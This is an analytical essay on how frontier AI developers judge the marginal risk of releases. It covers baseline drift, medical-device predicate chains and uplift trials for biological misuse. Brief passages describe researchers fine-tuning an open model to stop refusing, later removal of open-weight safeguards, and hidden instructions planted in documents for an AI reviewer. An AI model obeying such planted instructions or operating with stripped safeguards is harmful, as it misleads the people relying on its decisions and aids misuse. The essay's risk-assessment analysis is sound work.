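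Kagan accepts that if a reliable caller told a customer that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, there would be no objection to buying the 67th, apart from any encouragement it gave to others. A developer that knew for certain that a rival would build first could make the same argument, but few developers can know this. Kagan's calculation treats the other customers' choices as uncertain, but it also assumes that the shopper can't change them. That assumption is much less natural in an industry with three companies than in a supermarket.

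### Helping without making the difference

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher who replied to Kagan in 2011, thinks that looking for the difference an individual act makes is too narrow. She writes in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it won't make a difference, provided that it makes progress towards that outcome and isn't superfluous. She uses Parfit's case, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man about a drop, which seems too little for him to feel, but enough pints would relieve everyone's thirst.

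Nefsky is sceptical of the reply that people should contribute simply to play their part. She argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) that "playing a part" usually assumes that the contribution is useful, which is the point in question. If it only means expressing concern, people could do that just as well by holding up a banner and keeping their water. Similarly, a developer could sign a public statement about the dangers and carry on building.

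A single withdrawal may help in Nefsky's sense, because going from three developers to two is a step towards none. With ten developers, her view can explain why one withdrawal might matter even though it barely changes the risk. But this explanation works only if the others might stop too. Nefsky rejects the idea that someone has a reason to join a group that could have existed but certainly won't. She points out that this idea would give people a reason not to walk down a quiet street, because there would be a stampede if the whole city walked down it at once. So if the other developers are certain to continue, her account gives no reason to withdraw as a step towards a general halt, though the direct reduction in risk may still be a reason.

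### What one withdrawal can change

All these arguments leave room for the reply that a lone abstainer changes almost nothing. The calculation behind it holds the other two developers fixed at 80%. If one developer's withdrawal creates even a 10% chance that both of the others stop as well, the expected reduction is

0.1 × 89.28 + 0.9 × 2.88 = 11.52 points

which is four times as large. Glover makes a similar point about the weapons scientist. A candidate who loses the job to someone else will probably just complain about the lack of openings, while a candidate who refuses it on principle may slightly change what other scientists think of the work. He admits that most people have little influence of this kind and that a refusal by Bertrand Russell would count for much more. One of only three developers is surely closer to Russell's position than to that of an unknown chemist.

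Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice affects how many others make the same choice. When people sell a currency, confidence falls and more people sell. Entry into a race may work the same way, with each new developer persuading investors and governments that they need a developer of their own. Withdrawals might reverse the process. But it is hard to know where a spiral starts or how fast it will go.

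If the departing developer's staff and money went to its rivals and raised each rival's chance of success from 80% to 90%, the total risk would be 89.1%, only 0.18 points lower than if the developer had stayed. Withdrawal can also make things worse. Glover warns against asking only what would happen if everyone did the same, because a country in a nuclear standoff that reasoned this way might disarm alone and be destroyed.

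Parfit's 1988 draft describes a "flat valley", in which one person acting alone neither improves nor worsens the outcome, so even a slight chance that enough others will join is a sufficient reason to act. If acting alone makes things slightly worse, the situation is a coordination problem, and the decision depends on what the others are likely to do. The three developers don't quite fit either case, because one withdrawal already removes 2.88 points. But if withdrawing also meant losing a safety benefit worth more than that, they would face a coordination problem, and each might sensibly stay even though all three would be far better off if they all stopped.

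In his 1984 book, Parfit argued that someone in this position should not be satisfied with having made the best choice given what the others did. They ought to have persuaded the group to do something better together, if they could. A developer can act on this without withdrawing first, by offering to stop if both of the others do. The developer loses little by offering if the others refuse, and if they accept and each can check that the others have stopped, the risk falls by all 89.28 points.

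## What happens when each new release is compared with the last one?

A developer acting alone can also reach an unacceptable total risk through many small increases. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 2% a year, and a rule lets the developer release a new model if it raises that chance by no more than 5% of its current level. If every release uses the whole allowance, the first raises the chance to 2.1% and the twentieth raises it to 5.3% (2% × 1.05²⁰), even though each release complies with the rule.

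Baseline drift is a rise in total risk that occurs when people compare each step only with the one before. Some researchers call it "risk creep" or the "boiling frog" problem. If society had decided to accept at most a 5% risk per year, the nineteenth release would exceed that limit, even though it would look much like the eighteenth.

The rule also gives developers a reason to split a large step into smaller ones. A single increase of 10% fails, but two successive increases of 4.9% both pass, even though together they raise the risk by slightly more than 10%. Splitting also works when the limit is in percentage points. In the earlier example of novices planning a harmful biological procedure, the success rate was 22% with the developer's previous model and 30% with the new one, so the new model failed a 5-point limit. If the developer first released an intermediate version with a rate of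 26%, both releases would pass.

Even with a limit on how much risk each release can add, the yearly increase depends on the number of releases. If each release raises the risk by 5%, monthly releases raise it by 80% in a year. If ten companies each add 1% a month, their 120 increases multiply the risk by about 3.3 in a year. Koessler and colleagues advise stating increases in absolute terms, which would slow this growth but not cap it. If each of those 120 increases were 1% of the original risk instead of the current risk, the total would be 2.2 times the original.

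These are the worst results the rules allow, and the risk may rise more slowly. Some releases may add nothing, and if better defences cut the risk by 5% between releases, the total stays about level. But a developer that compares each release only with the last one can't tell whether the total is rising or staying level.

Some steps are also too small to notice. Suppose evaluators give 200 people the old model and another 200 the new one, and about 20% of each group succeed at a dangerous task. The margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points either way, so a real increase of 2 points will usually go undetected. After ten such increases, the success rate is 40%. A trial of the same size would almost certainly detect that increase if it compared the latest model with the first.

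*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* gives a 10% increase in one measure, such as accuracy, as an example of a change that evaluators might detect but that is not significant. It also recommends using small increases as a trigger for further testing. That seems sensible, since eight increases of 10% in a row would more than double the result.

### Fixed and moving baselines in company policies

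Drift can occur only if the baseline moves, and a post-AI baseline moves whenever anyone releases a more dangerous model. After reviewing developers' safety policies, Chen and Alaga warned that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while their combined risk became unacceptable.

It can be hard to tell from a company's policy which baseline it means. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) summarises its members' policies at the time. Microsoft considered how much a model added to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta looked for outcomes that people couldn't achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models. Both of these baselines move as new models are released. Amazon asked whether a model gave a material advantage over "other publicly available research or existing tools".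 It matters a lot whether other companies' models count as existing tools, and Williams and colleagues could conclude only that they might.

Chen and Alaga recommend that developers specify which type of baseline they use and disclose more about the factors that affect risk. They also want developers to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer can specify its baseline by adding a sentence to its policy, but preparing to reduce the combined risk requires some idea of how large that risk is.

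The Forum also acknowledges that several models that each stay below a company's threshold could together increase risk significantly. It adds that an irresponsible developer could release a risky model and so shift the baseline for everyone else. The baseline can also shift because some companies' policies let them relax their own safeguards in response to a competitor's.

Developers can't take back open weights, so a baseline that includes open models is easy to raise but hard to lower. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* concludes that a developer shouldn't justify an open release by comparing it with the developer's previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope". This warning is based on reasoning about how such comparisons work, not on measurements of how fast AI risk has grown.

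A moving baseline can get stricter over time instead of allowing more risk. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Each safer system sets a stricter standard for the next, so in theory the standard can only tighten. Regulators still have to decide what counts as "no more dangerous". The United States has used a rule of this kind for medical devices for fifty years, and it hasn't always worked.

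### Medical devices with long ancestries

A company can sell many kinds of medical device in the United States if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. This procedure is known as 510(k) clearance. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that the company has to show that its device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. But the predicate may have reached the market through a comparison with an older device, and so on, back to devices that companies sold before Congress set up the system in 1976. Congress meant 510(k) as a short-term measure while the FDA classified the devices already in use, according to *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an Institute of Medicine review that the FDA requested.

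The best-known failure is DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the hip's predicates, their predicates and so on, and found 95 devices. The FDA cleared the hip in 2008 because its surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size each resembled a feature of an earlier device, although its ball was larger. No earlier device had combined all three, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013).

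The chain ended at three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had left the market long before 2008 because patients with them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips. So even if every comparison in the chain had been accurate, the comparisons would have shown only that the new hip was as good as three that had already failed.

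The new hip failed as well. An Australian registry of joint replacements showed a high rate of repeat surgery after nine months, and the rate then got much worse. DePuy eventually recalled the hip voluntarily. Metal-on-metal hips often had repeat surgery rates at least four times those of traditional hips, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem before the hip went on sale.

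In the example of the twenty releases, the starting point was tolerable but the steps added up. With the hip implant, the starting point was bad, and at least one step combined familiar parts in an untested way. A reviewer who only compares a device with its predecessors can miss both problems. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a new model combines abilities that earlier models had separately.

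The FDA usually let new hip devices onto the market by comparing them with existing ones. *Improving the Postmarket Surveillance of Total Joint Arthroplasty Devices* counts 701 hip devices that the agency cleared this way, through 510(k), between 1976 and 1995, without requiring clinical data on safety and effectiveness. The agency approved only 34 through the stricter procedure that does require such data. Clearances rose from 42 in the first five years to 404 in the last five.

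Long ancestries are common for other devices too. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The median mesh cited one predicate directly but had 33 devices in its ancestry, and one mesh had 165. The ancestries covered seven generations on average. The true numbers are higher, because many older records don't identify a predicate. If each of seven generations were 5% riskier than the one before, the last would be 41% riskier than the original device. Nobody can do this calculation for real devices, because the FDA doesn't put a percentage on the difference in risk when it judges two devices equivalent.

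Companies can also compare a new device with a faulty one that its maker has recalled. Under the rules UCSF described in 2013, they could cite a device its maker had recalled voluntarily, unless the FDA had ordered it off the market or a court had found it misbranded. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices have a recalled predicate. It also notes that vague definitions of intended use have allowed the FDA to clear heavily altered or even novel devices as equivalent to old ones. Critics disagree about whether these problems discredit the whole procedure or only its use for risky and complex devices.

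In 2011 the Institute of Medicine concluded that no reform could turn 510(k) into a real evaluation of safety while equivalence to any previously cleared device remained the standard, and it recommended replacing the procedure. It found that nobody had ever systematically assessed the safety and effectiveness of the individual devices from before 1976, so equivalence to one of them, or to one of its descendants, couldn't establish that a device was safe. The FDA also found about 99.5% of devices with new technological characteristics to be substantially equivalent.

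The Institute was more cautious about the devices themselves. It saw no public health crisis and didn't suggest that any cleared device was unsafe, because the data couldn't support confident conclusions either way. It added that long use in clinics gives some confidence in the older devices. The hip is famous because it failed, so it doesn't show how often a chain of comparisons goes wrong. But the evidence shows that a long chain of approvals can exist without anyone having checked the total risk.

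### How drug trials limit drift

Medical researchers worry about a similar problem in drug trials, called biocreep. When an effective drug already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers often run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. A small loss of effectiveness may be acceptable if the new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects.

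Suppose a first drug cures 70% of patients, a placebo cures 50%, and the margin is 5 percentage points. A second drug that cures 65% might pass, and then serve as the comparison for a third that cures 60%. After four such trials, the fifth drug would cure 50%, the same as the placebo.

Well-run trials make this sequence very unlikely, because researchers have to show that the new drug is not worse by the full margin, and finding no significant difference isn't enough to show that. Suppose each trial is large enough that a drug exactly as good as the old one has a 90% chance of passing. A drug that is 5 points worse then has a 2.5% chance, and the chance that four such drugs in a row all pass is about 1 in 2.6 million. A drug that is 2.5 points worse passes about 37% of the time, but it would take eight of those in a row to lose all 20 points, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3,000.

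These odds assume that companies don't keep trying bad drugs until one passes, and that patients take what they are given. Sloppy trial conduct, which makes a good drug look useless in most trials, can make a bad drug look good in a non-inferiority trial. For example, if a third of the patients in both groups don't take their medicine, a real difference of 5 points shrinks to about 3.3, and the inferior drug's chance of passing rises from 2.5% to about 19%.

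Researchers can also prevent drift by comparing each new drug with the best existing one. If every new drug has to come within 5 points of that drug, a series of slightly worse drugs can't lower the standard.

AI developers could borrow both methods. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* describes two ways to apply a limit on uplift. A developer can check whether its average estimate is below the limit, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is below it. A model whose true uplift is exactly at the limit would pass the first test about half the time and the second about 2.5% of the time. If the interval includes the limit, the paper recommends testing more people.

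The stricter test mostly prevents large steps from passing by luck, but it doesn't stop small steps from adding up. A developer that can prove each release adds only 1 point will pass a 5-point limit every time, and after twenty releases it will have added 20 points. To prevent that, the developer has to compare its models with a fixed baseline.

### Freezing the baseline

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) uses a fixed baseline for one of the dangers it covers, AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023.

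Because the footnote sets the comparison at 2023, a later model still crosses the threshold and Anthropic's planned protections still apply. Without the footnote, once any available model could replace the specialist, a team would no longer "otherwise" need to recruit one. Every later model could then fall below the threshold, however capable it was.

The policy treats the automation of AI research similarly. One of its tests is whether the rate of progress has doubled compared with the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI. If Anthropic compared each year only with the previous one, progress could speed up by 60% every year without ever meeting that test.

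The Frontier Model Forum raises serious objections to a frozen baseline. It argues that such a baseline could hold back developers whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to keep to it without common industry standards. It also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if companies that make DNA to order get better at screening their customers, a given model may be less dangerous than it would have been in 2023.

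The most important objection to the frozen baseline is that it leaves out the tools attackers have gained since it was set. In the example of the novices, their success rate with the new model was 20 points higher than with the tools of 2023, but only 2 points higher than with a competitor's model. The 20-point difference is a good measure of how much more dangerous AI has made the world. But if attackers can easily switch to the competitor's model, withholding the new one would lower their success rate by only 2 points. Eventually, every useful model may be far above the 2023 baseline, and the comparison will no longer help distinguish dangerous releases from harmless ones.

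The old baseline also becomes harder to measure. Evaluators can tell people not to use modern AI during a trial, but can't make them forget what they have learned from it. They could reuse results from an old control group, but its members may have had different skills or done different tasks. The historical records behind the baseline in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* will become less relevant as the period before language models gets further away.

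A baseline can also be frozen in the wrong place, as the hips from before 1976 show. These problems seem a good reason to freeze the acceptable level of harm instead of the technology used for comparison. A limit of 5% a year means the same thing in 2030 as in 2023, whatever attackers can download by then. But someone then has to estimate the total risk, and developers often turn to marginal risk to avoid doing that. Until they can estimate the total reasonably well, comparing a release with 2023 gives a useful warning that many small steps have added up, and comparing it with current tools is still needed to estimate what that release will change.

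### Budgets and reviews

A regulator can also stop drift with a cumulative budget, which limits the total increase in risk across releases. Each release uses up part of the budget. If the risk starts at 2% a year and the limit is 3%, the budget is 1 percentage point. In the example of releases that each raise the risk by 5%, the first eight fit within the budget and the ninth doesn't. Splitting a release in two gains nothing, because the halves together use as much of the budget as the whole.

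If several companies share a risk budget, someone has to divide it among them. If it goes to whoever releases first, companies have a reason to hurry. *CENTRY* proposes a risk budget for AI, but that budget limits the risk from each component of a single AI system and isn't divided among developers.

Outsiders would also need to check that a company had stayed within its share, which would be hard at present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms that outsiders could verify. Small errors could also push the total over budget. If each of twenty releases adds 0.05 points more than its developer estimated, the errors add up to one point, the entire budget in the example.

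So someone has to re-estimate the total risk from time to time, instead of adding up past estimates. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that are supposed to assess the overall level of risk from its models, and it aims to have independent experts review them. Readers could compare each report with the first one as well as the one before it, which would make slow drift easier to see. But the reports don't limit the total risk, and Anthropic's current policy no longer commits the company to keeping the absolute risk from its own models at acceptable levels whatever other developers do.

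Reviewers can cause drift themselves by raising the risk threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies can update their thresholds to reflect changes in the risk from other models and in what society will tolerate. There may be good reasons to do so, but a threshold doesn't constrain anything if reviewers raise it whenever the risk gets close to it.

A review also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. On May 6, 2011, the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to carry out follow-up safety studies, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). It had cleared the ASR XL about three years earlier, and patients who already had a faulty hip could have it removed only through another operation. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues warn that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm will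 follow, because people can weaken the safeguards later. They recommend deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. Among the companies that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed, only Meta committed to looking for new kinds of risk after deployment or to updating its risk models with what it found.

Ziosi and colleagues list tracking how risk accumulates across the industry as one of the field's open problems. They attribute the problem to shortcomings in how people apply risk management, not to a lack of scientific consensus. This is mildly encouraging, because companies and regulators could start working on it without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

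Developers would have to start building new safeguards before the total risk reaches the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% a year, each release raises the risk by 5% of its current level, and the safeguards take as long to build as four releases. Developers would then have to start when the risk is about 4.1% a year, while every release is still passing.

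## How is the added risk of an AI system measured, and what have the studies found?

The examples so far have used invented success rates. To get real ones, researchers run trials in which some people have an AI model and others don't, or they test a new model against models that people can already download. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for turning such evidence into a judgment about marginal risk, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

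1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence that open models add risk, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Work out how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

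They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the seven offered no evidence of marginal risk. The six incomplete studies may have been right, but they couldn't show on their own that open models had made the world more dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged that open models for finding software flaws added little risk, partly because they knew of no attackers who had used them successfully, and partly because they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Both points could change as models improved, so the judgment holds only for early 2024. They judged that open models added substantial risk of sexualised images of real people made without their consent, even though such images were already common and a Telegram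 bot had produced over 100,000 of them with older techniques. People could fine-tune open models to depict a specific person, and using the result took much less skill than using Photoshop.

The six steps don't include weighing benefits against risks, and they don't cover harms that nobody has thought of. A developer that completes all six still has to decide whether to release its model.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, summarised the framework's six steps within months of their publication. In 2026, Tse and colleagues recommended the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter testing for those well below them. But they noted that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline.

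Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with twelve other open models. The company rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in four areas, partly because the model did not materially expand the threats compared with similar open models. On a test of molecular biology, Beam scored 48.5%, which placed it eighth of the 13 models but above the median expert biologist, who scores below 33%. Neither comparison measures how much Beam would help someone in practice.

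### Uplift trials

An uplift trial tests that directly. Researchers randomly assign participants either to get the AI model or to join a control group that has only other resources, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

The early trials found little evidence of added risk. In a study published in 2024, RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 64% of the time. According to Kapoor and colleagues, an OpenAI study from the same year also found no significant improvement over internet access.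 Gupta and colleagues say OpenAI's study lacked a control group, which seems to conflict with Kapoor and colleagues' account. RAND's study used models from the summer of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Researchers published three much larger or longer trials in 2026. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had novices do physical laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, had people write attack plans with and without an unreleased model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were written with the model.

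| Trial | Participants | Control group | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet, with AI blocked | 5.2% finished the main tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Ratio of 0.79, 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet, without AI | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Ordinary web search | Material uplift in one of four weapons domains | Uplift had to pass tests of significance and size in two comparisons |

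Hong and colleagues ran the most realistic of these trials, in which participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The 77 with AI could use the leading models of mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of them finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the control group. The AI group did better at one basic skill, growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the control group (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. Because this was one of many comparisons, it is weaker evidence than it would be alone.

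AI made a much bigger difference to work done at a computer. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts on three of four sets of problems. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had plenty of time, so this doesn't show that AI turned novices into experts. But the models alone often beat the novices using them, which suggests that the novices could have got more out of them. Almost 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little difficulty.

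*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, compares these two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That seems the natural interpretation, but the trials also differed in their tasks, their participants and how they measured success. The ratio of 4.16 is also hard to translate into risk without the success rates, because it could mean a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%.

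Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for what they called material uplift. The improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. Only the results for radiological weapons met this standard. In the chemical domain, the model helped people with the operational side of revising a plan, but that alone didn't count. A rise of 9 percentage points in experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success wouldn't count either. The standard protects against false alarms, but a developer using it could easily miss a moderate increase in risk.

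The experts also rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four domains, but only one domain showed material uplift. This suggests that a model can give excellent answers without making its users perform much better than people with a search engine. Amazon added safeguards before wider release, and the researchers report that the model stayed below the thresholds when they retested it.

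Other developers have run smaller trials. Gupta and colleagues report that participants using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 did 2.53 times as well as the control group. Zhang and colleagues say that trials of this kind often had only 8 to 10 participants, and that the uplift contributed to Anthropic's decision to treat the model as more dangerous. A small trial can overstate an effect, but needless safeguards usually do less harm than a missed danger, so it can be sensible to act on an alarming result even when the trial is too small for a good result to be reassuring. Anthropic now considers evidence of this kind alongside other evidence in its Risk Reports.

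### What a null result leaves open

A result is null when researchers find no statistically significant difference. Small trials can easily miss a real difference, and so can larger ones if hardly anyone succeeds at the task.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 19% of the control group and 40% of the group with AI would finish the main tasks. The tasks were much harder than expected, and so few people finished them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. A trial with a conventional two-sided test would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

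Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the trial's tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of finishing the main sequence by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the control group's 6.6% completion rate, that interval runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 9. A developer that allowed an increase of 5 points couldn't tell from this trial whether the models exceeded its limit. But the result is evidence against much larger effects, such as a tenfold increase.

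Counting only the people who finish also discards information. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing each step of a five-step project from 50% to 60%. The chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to 8%. In a trial with 77 people in each group, that means about two successes without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Hong and colleagues therefore also recorded partial progress, and the group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. This is a warning sign, but progress on early steps matters much less if almost everyone fails at a later one.

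A null result can also go out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined participants' notebooks and conversations to find out what went wrong in one of the tasks. The original analysis suggested that 56 people with AI had requested the right materials but only 12 had finished, so the main obstacle seemed to be a lack of practical skill. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

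This may overstate how easy the practical work was, since people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. But the models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a developer shouldn't use the 2025 result to argue that a current model is safe. The control group's results may stay valid for longer, since they don't depend on which model the other group had.

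### Choosing a control group when everyone has AI

A control group with "internet access" used to have no AI, but search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of their results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. Four members of the control group still reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a plain list of search results, but they could record AI use only on their own platform, so they couldn't rule out its use elsewhere.

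This kind of leak makes a model look less helpful than it is. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, but 40% of the control group secretly uses something equally good. The control group's success rate will be 18%, and the trial will show an uplift of 12 percentage points instead of 20.

A trial that deliberately gives the control group AI uses a post-AI baseline. Reflection AI ran a small trial of Beam in which the control group used Kimi K3, another open model, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Even a much larger trial of this kind would show only what Beam adds beyond Kimi K3, not how much the two models add together.

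Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen fixed baselines, 2023 for Anthropic and 2021 for OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which describes the right baseline as an open question.

Blocking AI doesn't fully recreate those years, because people remember what they have learned from it and can still read web pages written with its help. Before assigning participants to groups, Hong and colleagues gave them all four hours of training in using language models, which made the groups more comparable but made the control group a little less like the public of 2023. If today's control group does better than people would have done in 2023, the trial will underestimate how much AI has added since then. It could instead overestimate this if people have come to rely on AI and are worse at searching without it.

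### Testing the worst version of an open model

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so developers often compare models' test scores instead. OpenAI's researchers did this with the deliberately harmful version of gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises.

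The conclusion about biology depends heavily on what the model is compared with. The retrained model scored lower than a version of o3 that rarely refused on every in-house biology test except one, where it led by one point. It was generally more capable than the other open models tested, though one or more of them matched it on some tests. It beat human experts on some tests but scored well below them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk" over existing open models. The same scores could have led to a very different conclusion if the comparison had been with the tools available in 2021, the baseline in OpenAI's own safety framework.

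The baseline, meaning the models a new one has to beat, can change within a few weeks, as it did during this study. SecureBio, an outside organisation, found that the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model, in tests with a browser. Two more open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its comparison left them out, but OpenAI included both in its in-house tests.

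OpenAI also didn't retrain the other open models in the same way. An attacker could have made those more dangerous too, so the comparison probably overstates how much risk gpt-oss added. This supports the researchers' conclusion, but only if attackers could improve the rival models about as much. Some margins of error were several points wide, which makes a lead of 3 to 5 points hard to interpret. The researchers also acknowledged that they relied on test scores alone and that a model might add risk in other ways, such as by being easier to run or retrain.

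OpenAI's researchers warned that, because of baseline drift, developers of open models should also consider absolute risk. Their own model, gpt-oss, has since become part of the baseline. In 2026, Reflection AI compared Beam with twelve models, including gpt-oss.

### Skill barriers and average scores

A trial measures the average effect on its participants. The added risk also depends on how many people of each kind might try to do harm, which can matter more than the average effect.

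Suppose there are 100 trained attackers and 10,000 untrained ones. One AI model raises the trained attackers' chance of success from 20% to 30% and does nothing for the rest, which adds 10 successes. Another raises the untrained attackers' chance from 0.1% to 0.6% and does nothing for the trained ones, which adds 50. The second increase is much smaller in percentage points, and a trial would need more than 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The first model could still be worse, because trained attackers might do more harm each time they succeed. Comparing the two models' risk therefore requires estimates of the number of attackers and the harm per success, as well as the change in success rate.

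This is why developers worry about novices in particular. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, since the simplest path to misuse requires only basic skills. The laboratory trial partly supports this, because more than half of the control group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher. But very few people in either group finished the whole sequence, so inexperience was still a substantial barrier in 2025.

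People with intermediate skill may gain the most from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues didn't find that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but they could check this for only one task, and all their participants had very little laboratory experience. A trial that recruits only beginners can't show how much a model would help a biology graduate. Researchers would need to test several skill levels separately and then estimate how many potential attackers are at each level, which is a question more for intelligence agencies than for biologists.

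### Replacing an existing process

Organisations that want to replace part of an existing process with AI have a simpler problem. They can use Chen and colleagues' MARIA method to compare the old process with the new one without knowing which past decisions were right.

The method uses three kinds of comparison. Evaluators can test how predictable each system is, for example by running it repeatedly on the same input or rewording the input slightly. They can compare capability, including speed, cost and how often the system agrees with human reviewers. They can also make the systems compete in simple games, such as trying to persuade each other. One system counts as better overall only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. If each system is better on some measure, the evaluators call them incomparable and say what further tests might show which is better.

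Chen and colleagues tried the first two kinds of comparison in their case study of replacing one of two human reviewers with an AI. The AI scored the same application consistently across ten runs, but it agreed with human reviewers less than those reviewers agreed with each other. It also shifted scores slightly in ways that might favour large vendors. The process became faster, but an applicant could now hide instructions to the AI in a document.

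These are useful things to know before replacing a reviewer, and the organisation can learn them without estimating the total harm from bad decisions. But a consistent reviewer isn't necessarily accurate, since it could make the same mistake every time. The method also assumes that the AI brings no new kind of risk serious enough to overwhelm existing safeguards. Hidden instructions are a new kind of risk, so someone has to check that assumption separately.

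A comparison like this is enough when the old process is acceptable, the new system really replaces it, and people can notice mistakes and switch back. The number of decisions also has to stay about the same. If an AI reviewer makes 2% fewer mistakes per application but the organisation uses it to process ten times as many applications, total mistakes will rise almost tenfold.

Releasing an AI model to the public rarely meets these conditions. The new model doesn't remove the old ones, and with open weights the developer can't switch back.

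## Can running evaluations and red-team tests cause harm?

Testing a model can cause harm even if nobody publishes the results. The model may act on the outside world during the test. Researchers may lose control of a dangerous model they created to study. A good result can also lead a developer to drop safeguards that the model needed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

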